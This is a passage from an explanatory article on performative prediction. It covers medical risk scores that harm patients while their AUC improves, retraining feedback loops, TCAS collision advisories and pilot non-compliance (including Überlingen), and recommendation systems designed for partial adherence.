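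This doesn't mean she should stop taking her tablets. Doctors probably prescribed them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk of heart disease but isn't included in the model. Statisticians call this confounding. Something that affects both who gets a treatment and the outcome makes the treatment look better or worse than it is. The school records had the same problem when only keen students studied. Fitting the model only to untreated people doesn't solve it, because they are still the people whose doctors saw no need for the drug.

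### Accurate models that do harm

Anyone who compared predictions with results in the 12 per cent example would notice the extra heart attacks. But many hospitals and researchers judge a model mainly by its AUC, and van Amsterdam and colleagues, in the version of their paper published in 2025, prove that the AUC can stay the same or improve while the model harms patients. They consider a treatment that patients either receive or don't, an outcome that either happens or doesn't, and two groups of patients who differ in one feature. Their proof relies on four conditions:

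- Before the hospital adopted the model, doctors treated everyone or nobody.
- Doctors now treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and this rule separates the two groups.
- The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.
- In both groups, some patients have the outcome and some do not, both before and after the change.

The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it, and harmful if either group then does worse than before. A model is certain to be self-fulfilling if the treatment doesn't make the predicted outcome less likely in either group, and certain not to be if the treatment makes it less likely in both. A model is harmful exactly when doctors withdraw treatment from a group that it was helping, or give it to a group that it hurts. None of these conditions depends on the model's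 accuracy on past patients, so even an excellent result in a validation study doesn't rule out harm.

Their main example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and keeps radiotherapy for the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. The hospital therefore withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond better to it.

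Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the patients have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises survival from 20 to 40 per cent in the fast-growing group and makes no difference in the slow-growing group, where survival is 60 per cent. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' proof shows that, with only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that were among patients with fast-growing ones. While patients with fast-growing tumours receive radiotherapy, both shares are 0.60, so the AUC is 0.60. When they no longer receive it, the shares become 0.75 and 0.67, and the AUC rises to 0.71, but overall survival falls from 50 to 40 per cent. The model ranks patients better because the patients it predicted would die sooner have lost the treatment that was keeping some of them alive.

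A helpful model can also look like a failure. Suppose two untreated groups of equal size have heart attack risks of 30 and 10 per cent. If doctors use the model to start treating the high-risk group and lower its risk to 15 per cent, the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks.

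Under the four conditions, only one group's treatment changes, so the direction of the AUC shows whether that group is doing better or worse:

| Who gets treatment under the new rule | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good prospects | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good prospects | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
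| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The paper offers this as a way to find out whether a model already in use has done harm, not for approving new ones. The first condition also rules out many real cases, including the earlier example where doctors treated 80 per cent of patients. Harmful self-fulfilling models still appeared in the paper's simulations when it dropped the assumption that the treatment works in the same direction for everyone. Some harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

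Hospitals could also check calibration by comparing the predicted risks with how often the outcome occurs. This would reveal the error in the radiotherapy model, which predicts 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 20 per cent now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past patients stays calibrated only if doctors don't change anyone's treatment, or change it only where this doesn't affect the outcome. So a model that improves treatment also loses its calibration. The direction of the error is more informative, because a group that does worse than predicted by a model that was well calibrated on past patients is doing worse than it used to, though the cause may be something else that changed at the same time, such as another hospital policy. They think the monitoring recommended by American and European medicines regulators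 focuses too much on predictive performance to catch this kind of harm.

### Retraining on patients whom the score affected

When a model's predictions stop matching the results, developers often retrain it on recent patients. In the 12 per cent example, the new records show a risk of 20 per cent, so the retrained model predicts 20 per cent and doctors treat everyone. The risk drops to 10 per cent, the next model predicts 10 per cent, and doctors treat nobody. The predictions will alternate between 20 and 10 per cent for as long as the hospital keeps the threshold. No prediction can match the risk it leads to, because any figure up to 15 per cent leads to a risk of 20 per cent and any higher figure leads to 10 per cent.

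*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) studies this process when doctors respond more gradually. It shows that successive models can either settle on one prediction or end up alternating between two, depending on how strongly doctors react, and argues that neither result is desirable. Suppose that doctors treat 5 per cent of the group for each percentage point of reported risk. A report of 12 per cent leads them to treat 60 per cent of patients, which produces a risk of 14 per cent. The next reports are 14, 13 and 13.5 per cent, and later ones approach 13.3. A report of 13.3 per cent matches the risk that results from it, but doctors can't learn from it that an untreated patient's risk is 20 per cent.

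Retraining can also make a bad decision permanent. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model predicts a 9 per cent chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts 0 per cent. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will have no record of it, because none of them will have received the treatment.

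Scotland has had to update a score that was already in national use. Each month, its public health service calculates nearly every resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission, and general practitioners can see the results. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) presents the fourth version, built from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018, when the third version was in use. The new version predicted admissions better than the old one. But if doctors had been using the old scores to keep some patients out of hospital, those patients would look safer in the records than they would be without that help. The paper discusses safe updating as a practical challenge for scores like this one.

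### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to estimate the risk under each treatment the doctor is considering, which researchers call prediction under intervention. Developers who rely on ordinary medical records need to have measured everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and, as van Geloven and colleagues explained in 2020, they cannot use the data to check whether they have. Developers also need records of similar patients who did and did not receive the treatment. If doctors had sent every asthmatic patient to intensive care, no statistical method could determine from the records alone what would happen to such patients at home. Conditional forecasts in general have the same problem with actions that nobody takes.

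Randomised trials avoid confounding, but they tend to be small and to exclude many kinds of patient. Developers can compromise by taking the effect of treatment from a trial and everything else from ordinary records. In the 12 per cent example, if a trial has shown that treatment halves the risk, the untreated risk r must satisfy

r × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 12%,

which gives 20 per cent. This works only if the treated and untreated patients were otherwise alike. Sperrin and colleagues consider a similar correction for statins "pragmatic and promising".

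*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) explains that blood pressure drugs commonly appear harmful in models built purely for prediction, as they did in PREDICT. Forcing a model to use the drugs' true effect can therefore make its predictions less accurate. The paper proposes using one model to predict the patient's risk if current treatment continues, and a second to calculate how changing treatment would alter that risk.

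All of this depends on good records of treatment. The calculation above requires a record that 80 per cent of patients received the drug, and more realistic ones require the dates on which each patient started and stopped, along with the test results that prompted the decision. Once a score is in use, hospitals also need to know whose care it affected. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports a simulation study and its recommendation that hospitals start tracking this promptly, because one model can spoil the data for others. Balcarcel and colleagues also propose measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations, which helps distinguish a wrong prediction from a successful intervention. Such records take work to keep and still leave out whatever a doctor noticed but did not write down.

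Liley and colleagues suggested in 2020 that hospitals could keep a "hold-out" set of patients to whom the score is not applied. This is much like the random erasures that train a counterfactual oracle, and it has a similar drawback, since these patients lose any benefit the score would have brought. The hold-out set also shows only the risk under usual care. In the example, doctors would still treat 80 per cent of the hold-out patients, and the model would still predict a risk of 12 per cent.

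Researchers can run a cluster-randomised trial to test whether a model helps patients. They randomly choose which hospitals or care teams get the model, then compare patient outcomes between those with it and those without it. This measures the combined effect of the predictions and doctors' responses to them, so researchers don't have to assume a response policy. But these trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model or the usual treatment may have changed.

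Some researchers are therefore looking for cheaper tests, but these again rely on assumptions about how doctors respond to predictions. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) deals with models that developers keep updating. It assumes that patients receive treatment exactly when their predicted risk reaches the threshold, which means full compliance, although many doctors follow such recommendations only part of the time. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) uses an earlier trial of several models to set limits on the effect of a new one that no trial has tested. It assumes that when a model performs better overall, its correct predictions do more good and its wrong ones do more harm. That is plausible if doctors rely more on models with a good record, but it could fail if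 they don't know which models those are.

Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require developers to report how a model's predictions, and the treatments that follow, might affect its later performance. In their 2024 paper, van Geloven and colleagues want guidelines to require developers to state which treatment decisions a model is meant to support and what treatment its risk estimates assume.

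## Aircraft collision warnings and the pilot who may not obey

Engineers designed the collision warnings in airliners for a pilot who does promptly and exactly what the warning says. This is the full-compliance assumption, whereas most medical risk scores are correct only while doctors carry on as before. All large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Once a second, TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and works out their distance and altitude from the replies.

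TCAS cannot steer the aircraft. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, explain that TCAS may measure another aircraft's distance and altitude better than the crew can, but has no information about bad weather, high ground, aircraft without transponders or the controller's instructions. This is a major reason regulators allow it only to advise.

The first warning, "traffic, traffic", comes 20 to 48 seconds before a predicted collision and prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, an instruction such as "climb, climb", called a resolution advisory, follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision and gives a target vertical speed. The pilots should then switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. TCAS never advises a turn, because it cannot measure the other aircraft's direction accurately enough to choose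 between left and right.

### The pilot that TCAS was built for

TCAS chooses its advice in four steps:

1. It extends the other aircraft's present path in a straight line.
2. It calculates two paths for its own aircraft, a climb and a descent. In each, the pilot does nothing for 5 seconds, then accelerates at 0.25g (a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity) until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute.
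3. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft when they are closest.
4. It picks the gentlest instruction in that direction that still leaves enough distance.

If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two systems coordinate by data link so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives a climb instruction 25 seconds before its closest point to another aircraft. A pilot who responds as predicted will gain about 460 feet by then. One who starts five seconds later will gain about 335 feet, and one who ignores the instruction will gain nothing. A pilot who descends just as quickly will end up about 920 feet below the predicted position.

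Few pilots respond as assumed. Kuchar and Drumm report that during eight months of radar monitoring around Boston in 2005 and 2006, only 13 per cent of responses to climb instructions began within 5 seconds and reached 1,500 feet per minute. In another 63 per cent of cases, the aircraft moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24 per cent it went the opposite way.

Other researchers have counted any roughly correct response as compliance. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (2018), cite an American study that found compliance of 41 per cent for climbs and 59 per cent for descents, and a European study that found 59 per cent for the two combined. In their own analysis, they count a pilot as complying if the aircraft reaches just 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds.

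A later European study, Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?*, covered nine million flight hours. It reports that crews followed only 38 per cent of all advisories and ignored or flew against 58 per cent. Responses were much better 12 seconds after the advisory. The studies used different criteria and counted different kinds of advisory, so these figures don't show that pilots have become less obedient.

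Pilots themselves report fewer lapses. In *TCAS RA Survey*, which covered the five years ending in 2017, about 15 per cent of the pilots who had received an advisory said they had been involved in a case where the crew did not follow one. An adviser that learned how pilots respond by asking them would probably overestimate their compliance.

### Good reasons to ignore a warning

Some of this disobedience is sensible. American crews may disregard an advisory if they think following it would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51 per cent of American advisories occurred when the aircraft were safely separated in altitude by 500 feet, the standard distance between an aircraft flying by sight and one flying on instruments. Another 12 per cent occurred as aircraft approached parallel runways. In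 good weather, controllers often let pilots on these approaches stay apart by watching each other, but TCAS cannot detect this. A pilot who obeyed a climb instruction there would usually have to abandon the landing and try again.

A low compliance rate therefore shows that the calculation behind the advice is often wrong about what the aircraft will do next, but it doesn't measure how often pilots put their passengers at risk. These errors matter because TCAS keeps recalculating during an encounter and may strengthen or reverse its instruction.

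### Two crews, two responses

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tu-154 passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on a collision course at 36,000 feet above Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS. Kuchar and Drumm describe what happened, drawing on the official German accident report. Forty-three seconds before the collision, a controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before the controller had finished speaking, TCAS told them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew obeyed TCAS and the Russian crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. TCAS then told the Russian crew to climb faster and the DHL crew to descend faster. The aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people aboard.

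The coordinated advice would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. Once the Russian crew had chosen to descend, the best advice was the reverse, with the DHL aircraft climbing. TCAS could issue reversals, but four conditions had to hold:

- The aircraft with priority had to trigger the reversal. Priority went to the aircraft with the lower transponder address, which was the Russian one.
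- The present advice had to lead to too little separation.
- The reversed advice had to lead to enough separation.
- The aircraft had to be at least 100 feet apart vertically.

The second condition failed because TCAS assumed full compliance. The system on the Russian aircraft calculated its path as if the crew were about to climb, and on that path the two aircraft would miss each other. It kept predicting enough separation until the last few seconds, even though the Russian aircraft was descending. Giving priority to the DHL aircraft would probably not have helped, because the two stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically and the fourth condition would have failed.

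European researchers identified ten events, including this one, in which an aircraft flew against its advisory, no reversal followed, and the result was a collision or near miss. From the flight hours they had examined, they estimated that such situations arose more than fifty times a year in Europe and might cause a collision there every four years. They proposed that TCAS check whether the aircraft's recent vertical movement matched the advice. If it did not, TCAS would base its predictions on the aircraft's actual vertical speed instead of the expected response. They also proposed dropping the 100-foot condition. Together, the two changes would have produced a reversal at Überlingen whichever aircraft had priority.

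Regulators also tried to make pilots more predictable. According to Airbus (2023), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and national authorities decided after the accident that TCAS advisories should take precedence over controllers' instructions. That removes one reason for two crews to respond differently, but in the later European figures many pilots still don't respond in the way TCAS is designed for.

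### A pilot who may respond at any second

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (2011), included uncertainty about the pilot's response in the choice of advice from the start. They treated collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The state includes the positions and speeds of both aircraft, the current advisory and whether the pilot is following it. The system can stay silent or issue, strengthen, weaken, reverse or end an advisory.

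Each outcome has a cost. A near collision, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, costs 1. A first alert costs 0.01, a stronger one 0.009 and a reversal another 0.01. An alert is therefore worth giving only if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than about one percentage point. The expected cost of taking action a in state s, with k seconds left, is

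J_k(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min J_{k−1}(s′, a′).

C is the immediate cost, and T is the probability that the next state will be s′. The sum covers every possible next state, and the minimum is over the next action a′. A computer starts from the last second and works backwards, storing the results in tables. In flight, the system looks up the action with the lowest expected cost.

T includes the response policy. When an advisory appears, the pilot has a 1/6 chance of starting to follow it at once, and another 1/6 chance each second while the advisory lasts. The average delay is 5 seconds, the same as in TCAS, but it varies widely. About a third of these pilots have not responded after 5 seconds, and 13 per cent have not responded after 10.

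The researchers built two versions, which differ in what happens when the advice changes. In both, the pilot takes up the new advisory with probability 1/4 each second. In the "linear" model, which has 13 pilot states, a pilot who doesn't take it up stops following any advice. In the "quadratic" model, which has 49, a pilot who was following the old advisory keeps following it with probability 3/4, which is more dangerous if the new advice is to go the other way.

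This difference changes the advice. Suppose both aircraft are flying level and the pilot has begun to respond to an instruction to descend. Under the linear model, telling the pilot to descend faster is never the best action, because there is a 3/4 chance that the new instruction will make the pilot stop responding. Under the quadratic model, the pilot will at least continue the original descent, so the stronger instruction is sometimes worth giving. The quadratic model also leads to reversals in more situations, to allow for the time the pilot may spend going the wrong way.

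### Watching whether the pilot complies

The system cannot see directly whether the pilot has decided to follow the advice, so it keeps a probability for each possible response and updates it every second from the aircraft's vertical speed:

new b(s′) ∝ p(observed vertical speed | s′) × Σ T(s, a, s′) × old b(s).

The sum predicts what the pilot is doing now from the previous estimate, and the first term corrects that prediction using the latest measurement. Suppose the predicted chance that the pilot has begun to climb is 1/6, and the observed change in speed is ten times as likely if the pilot is climbing as if not. The chance then rises to 2/3. The system weights the expected penalty of each action by these probabilities and chooses the action with the lowest total.

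In an example the researchers chose, the system tells the pilot to descend and strengthens the instruction two seconds later. At first it assigns almost no probability to the pilot obeying, but ten seconds after the pilot begins to respond, that probability has reached 0.95. The aircraft pass 441 feet apart vertically. TCAS gives the same first instruction six seconds later than the new system, too late to prevent a near collision.

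A running estimate like this would address the fault that mattered at Überlingen, where TCAS predicted a climb that never began. By 2011, TCAS also had rules for reversing an advisory when its own aircraft was moving in the opposite direction. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer list not needing such rules as an advantage of their method.

### Half a million simulated encounters

The researchers tested their two designs on half a million encounters generated from a model based on nine months of radar data. They compared the designs with TCAS and with a third design that used the same method but assumed a perfectly regular pilot. They tested each system with regular pilots, pilots who followed the linear model, and pilots who followed the quadratic model. The first three rows of the table give near collisions per 100,000 encounters.

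| Simulated pilots | Designed for regular pilots | Designed for linear model | Designed for quadratic model | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 5.78 | 5.86 | 7.28 | 11.3 |
| Linear model | 14.0 | 7.19 | 7.86 | 26.9 |
| Quadratic model | 9.31 | 6.45 | 6.73 | 20.6 |
| Encounters with an alert | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.0% | 47.5% |

The design for regular pilots had 142 per cent more near collisions when pilots varied under the linear model, and 61 per cent more when they varied under the quadratic one. Some of that increase would occur whatever the system assumed, because unpredictable pilots are harder to protect. Comparing designs on the same pilots is a fairer way to measure the effect of the wrong assumption. The design for regular pilots had 95 per cent more near collisions with linear-model pilots than the design made for that group, and 38 per cent more with quadratic-model pilots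 than the design made for that group.

Designing for irregular pilots had only small drawbacks when pilots turned out to be regular. The linear design then had 5.86 near collisions per 100,000 encounters, compared with 5.78 for the design that assumed regularity. Standard errors in the study averaged about 10 per cent of the estimates, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The linear design alerted crews in 12.9 per cent of encounters instead of 11.5 per cent, or about one extra alert for every 70 encounters. The quadratic design's more detailed model of the pilot brought no visible benefit here. It had 7.28 near collisions per 100,000 encounters with regular pilots, and it did no better than the linear design even with the pilots it was made for.

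The comparison with TCAS is less secure. The simulation left out the imperfect sensors that TCAS has to work with, and the other aircraft never had a collision avoidance system. The simulated pilots were also more cooperative than many real ones. Under the model, every pilot eventually obeys the first advisory if it stays on long enough, and none deliberately flies against it from the start, as the Russian crew did. The researchers chose the 1/6 to match the usual 5-second average instead of estimating it from records.

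### Why an average compliance rate is too optimistic

The probability of 1/6 was also the same in every encounter, although compliance depends heavily on the circumstances. Londner and Moss studied 80,955 climb and descend advisories that American radars recorded between 2008 and 2016. Pilots complied with 56 per cent of them overall, but with only 29 per cent of those that opposed the aircraft's current vertical movement, compared with about 71 per cent of the rest. On approaches to parallel runways, they complied with 45 per cent of advisories, and with 7 per cent of those that also opposed the aircraft's movement.

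Some of the contrast comes from how the researchers defined compliance. On parallel approaches, aircraft that were close together and already descending at around 500 to 1,000 feet per minute "complied" with descend instructions 99.98 per cent of the time. But an aircraft continuing its normal descent to the runway passes the 400-feet-per-minute test even if the pilot ignores the warning.

Londner and Moss then simulated nearly four million encounters, many of them dangerous, leaving out parallel approaches. In one version every pilot had a 66 per cent chance of complying, while in another the probability varied between encounters but still averaged 66 per cent. They measured the risk ratio, which is the chance of a near collision with TCAS divided by the chance without it. Varying the probability raised this ratio by 21 per cent when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11 per cent when only one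 did.

The average is misleading because pilots in this simulation were less likely to comply when compliance would have helped most. Write ρ for the chance that the pilot complies in a given encounter, and B for how much complying would reduce the chance of a near collision. The average reduction in risk is

mean(ρB) = mean(ρ) × mean(B) + Cov(ρ, B),

where the covariance Cov(ρ, B) is negative if ρ tends to be low when B is high. Suppose that in half of encounters pilots comply 90 per cent of the time and remove a risk of 1 per cent, and in the other half they comply 40 per cent of the time and remove a risk of 9 per cent. Using the averages, 65 per cent compliance and a 5 per cent benefit, TCAS appears to lower the risk by 3.25 percentage points. It really lowers it by 2.25.

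The size of the effect in Londner and Moss's simulation is uncertain, because they took compliance rates from recorded encounters that were mostly safe and applied them to dangerous ones. Some of the lowest rates came from aircraft flying side by side, whose pilots could probably see each other. Simulated aircraft with the same recorded characteristics were typically flying head-on, and a real pilot in that position might be quicker to obey. The error would still be in the same direction whenever pilots comply least in the encounters where compliance matters most.

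Compliance rates can also change which instruction is best. Outside parallel approaches, pilots in the radar records followed 58 per cent of climb instructions and 69 per cent of descend instructions. Suppose a climb instruction would cut the risk by 50 percentage points if followed, and a descend instruction by 45. A system that assumed full compliance would choose the climb. At the recorded compliance rates, however, the climb instruction would cut the risk by an average of 29 points and the descend instruction by about 31, so the descent would be the better choice. Operations researchers have developed a general theory of choosing advice for people who follow only some of it.

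### New tables and obedient autopilots

The planned successor to TCAS is ACAS X, which chooses its advice from tables optimised against a probabilistic model, much as Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's designs did. European rules have allowed airlines to use ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, instead of the latest TCAS since March 2025, according to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*. But AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reported in June that no airline had yet deployed it. Cam Morast, a product manager at the equipment maker ACSS, told AIN not to expect it until 2035 to 2040 under present American rules, which require it only on entirely new types of aircraft.

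That could change. After a midair collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, American accident investigators recommended requiring ACAS X on new airliners and fitting it to existing ones. Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that House and Senate negotiators agreed in November 2026 on rules for ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. They had not yet settled the provisions on military aircraft.

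Simulations have found fewer near collisions and fewer unnecessary alerts with ACAS Xa than with TCAS. However, Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2019) point out in *Development of a Collision Avoidance Validation and Evaluation Tool (CAVEAT)* that the main validation report gives little information about how pilots were assumed to respond. ICAO's standard for such tests uses a pilot model with fixed delays and accelerations. The choice of pilot model could matter a great deal, because the design for regular pilots in the 2011 study looked excellent only until the pilots' responses varied.

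Airbus has instead changed its aircraft to bring responses closer to the assumed one. With its "AP/FD TCAS" function, crews can let the autopilot fly the advisory or fly it by hand with guidance on their displays. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, all A350s and A380s have the function, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. About a third of the A330s and A320-family aircraft in service had it by September 2021. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research body, has studied extending automatic responses to every aircraft with TCAS, because pilots often don't give the expected response.

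An autopilot removes the pilot's delay and hesitation, but also the pilot's judgment about whether the advice is needed. If half of American advisories still concern aircraft that are safely apart, an autopilot that follows all of them will make many manoeuvres that a pilot looking out of the window would have skipped.

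## Recommendations designed for people who follow only some of them

A shop or hospital that buys a recommendation system usually leaves the decision to its staff, whereas an airline can let the autopilot respond to a collision warning. Staff often reject the recommendations. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71 per cent of the time, which lowered profitability by 5.8 per cent. Many patients don't follow advice either. The World Health Organization puts long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness as low as 50 per cent.

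Some overrides are sensible. At the car-parts retailer, overrides raised profits on newer products, for which the tool had little sales history, and lowered them on products in decline. In Alibaba's warehouses, workers packed some orders into smaller boxes than the algorithm recommended, because it did not account for items that fold or squash. Other workers switched to larger boxes, perhaps to save effort. Researchers then predicted which orders had more than a 50 per cent chance of an override and changed the recommended box for those orders. Overrides fell by 19 per cent and packing time by 4.5 per cent.

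The Alibaba researchers adjusted their advice with an ad hoc rule. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet wanted a general method for choosing recommendations when people will follow only some of them.

### Mixing advice with old habits

Their model is the mixed-response assumption, applied afresh at every step of a task:

effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy.

A policy here gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a single decision, such as whether to study for an exam, how often the person follows advice (θ) changes the forecast but not the recommendation. If studying is worth the effort, the adviser should recommend it no matter how rarely the student listens.

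That can change when one decision leads to another. Like the designers of the newer collision warnings, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use a Markov decision process, but they maximise rewards instead of minimising costs. Later rewards count for less, with a discount factor of 0.5 halving a reward's value for each step of delay. A policy's return is its expected total discounted reward.

Their main example has five states. From State 1 the person goes to State 2 or State 3, and from there to State 4 or State 5, where they stay permanently. State 4 gives a reward of 1 at every step, State 2 gives 0.1, and the others give nothing. State 2 could represent a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing.

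| Policy | From State 1 | From State 2 | From State 3 | Return at discount 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | to 3 | to 5 | to 4 | 0.5 |
| Recommended plan | to 2 | to 4 | to 5 | 0.55 |

Both policies reach State 4 after two steps, which is worth 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. The recommended plan earns another 0.05 by passing through State 2. No policy does better if the doctor follows it exactly. If the doctor follows each recommendation with probability θ, however, the return is

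0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95).

At θ = 0.5 this comes to 0.275, little more than half of what the doctor earned without advice. The plan does worse than no advice at every adherence level between 0 and 0.95.

At θ = 0.5, four paths are equally likely. A doctor who follows both recommendations earns 0.55, and one who follows neither earns 0.5. A doctor who follows only the first starts the new treatment, then returns to old habits that don't suit it, and earns 0.05. A doctor who follows only the second starts in the usual way, then follows a recommendation meant for a state that obedient doctors never reach, and earns 0. The average is 0.275.

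The adviser can easily correct that last instruction by sending doctors from State 3 to State 4. This makes no difference to obedient doctors and raises the return at θ = 0.5 to 0.4, which is still worse than giving no advice. The remaining loss comes from doctors who take the first step of an unfamiliar plan and then revert to habit. The corrected plan beats the baseline only when θ is above 0.9. Below that, the adviser does best by recommending what the doctor already does.

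Partial compliance can also do better than either full compliance or none. If State 5 gave a reward of 2 at every step instead of nothing, the original plan would still earn 0.55 and the baseline 0.5, but a doctor who followed half the recommendations would earn 0.775, because each policy would have something the other lacked. Partial compliance can beat both policies only when neither is the best available.

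### How the best advice depends on θ

To find the best recommendation, the adviser replaces the result of each action with an average of that result and the result of the person's habit:

v(s) = max over a of [θ × Q(s, a) + (1 − θ) × Q(s, habit)].

Here v(s) is the value of being in state s, and Q(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a plus the discounted value of the next state. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with altered rewards and probabilities, so standard methods solve it quickly.

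As the adherence level θ changes, the best recommendation stays the same over a range of values and then switches. When θ is close enough to 1, the best plan for someone who always follows advice is still the best advice. If the baseline is the best recommendation at one adherence level, it is also the best at every lower level. Advice chosen this way never does worse than the baseline, and its return never falls as θ rises.

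Advice that assumes full compliance has no such guarantee. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, it can fall short of the baseline by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof uses the same five states with a discount factor close to 1, so that a mistake reduces the person's rewards far into the future. With a discount factor of 0.99 and θ = 0.5, the baseline returns about 98 and the original plan about 49. The theorem concerns the absolute loss, and in the five-state example the loss never exceeds half of the baseline's return.

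In this model, the best recommendation is the same whether people disobey at random or with hostile intent. The hostile person must follow the advice to a degree of at least θ at each step, but can follow it more closely whenever that does more damage. Under the best recommendation, following the advice is always at least as good as following the habit, so the person does the most damage by following the advice as little as the rules allow. The equivalence covers only the best recommendation, and a badly chosen one may lead to different results under random and hostile disobedience.

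There is an important exception. Some people adopt a whole plan or none of it, perhaps because they worry about being inconsistent. If a person adopts the plan with probability θ and otherwise keeps the baseline throughout, the expected return is

θ × return of the plan + (1 − θ) × return of the baseline.

The best recommendation is then the plan with the highest return, whatever θ is. In the five-state example, a doctor who adopts the whole plan half the time earns 0.525 on average, while a doctor who decides separately at each step whether to follow the advice, and does so half the time, earns 0.275. The adviser therefore can't determine from the compliance rate alone whether to adjust its recommendations.

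Grand-Clément and Pauphilet used two simulated problems to measure how much worse the results are when recommendations ignore partial compliance. In the first, a machine deteriorates through eight conditions, the last of which is a breakdown, and its owner can repair it or wait. The best plan for an owner who always complies is to wait in the first four conditions and repair from the fifth onwards. In the second, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose for a patient in one of five states of health. The best plan for a doctor who always complies is a low dose in the two healthiest states and a high dose in the others. The table compares these plans with the best recommendation for each adherence level.

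| What the person does without advice | Adherence level above which the plan is still the best advice | Largest loss from recommending it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner never repairs the machine | 0.88 | 13.3% |
| Doctor always gives a low dose | 0.82 | 6.5% |
| Doctor always gives a medium dose | 0.51 | 1.0% |
| Doctor always gives a high dose | 0.20 | close to 0% |

For an owner who repairs the machine only after it breaks, the largest loss was 4 per cent, and the loss was about 0.5 per cent or less when θ was at least 0.35. The person's habits therefore matter as much as how often they follow the advice. A doctor who always gives a high dose is already protecting the sickest patients, so ignoring the advice does those patients little harm. The simulations assume that the adviser knows θ and the baseline exactly, which no real adviser does.

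### When to say nothing

In this model, recommending the usual action has the same effect as staying silent. Other researchers treat silence as a separate option, partly because constant advice can be annoying. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the adviser "defer", which leaves the person to act as usual.

They also define θ differently, as the total probability that the person takes the recommended action. A student with θ = 0.2 who normally studies with probability 0.3 would therefore study less often after being advised to study, so the adviser would do better to give no advice. Under Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's definition, advice to study never makes the student less likely to study.

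In Chen and colleagues' work, the adviser has to learn θ, which can vary by state and recommendation. Their first algorithm starts by assuming that people follow every recommendation, then lowers its estimates of θ as it observes them disobey. This works because higher adherence never reduces the best achievable return. If the algorithm overestimates θ for some recommendation, it will keep trying that recommendation until it has observed that people don't follow it.

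A second algorithm also learns the task and the person's habits, and it decides when to give advice. The designers subtract a penalty β from the reward for each piece of advice. The adviser then gives advice only where good advice from that point on is worth at least β more than giving no more advice. If users find it hard to choose β, they can set a limit instead, such as three pieces of advice per game.

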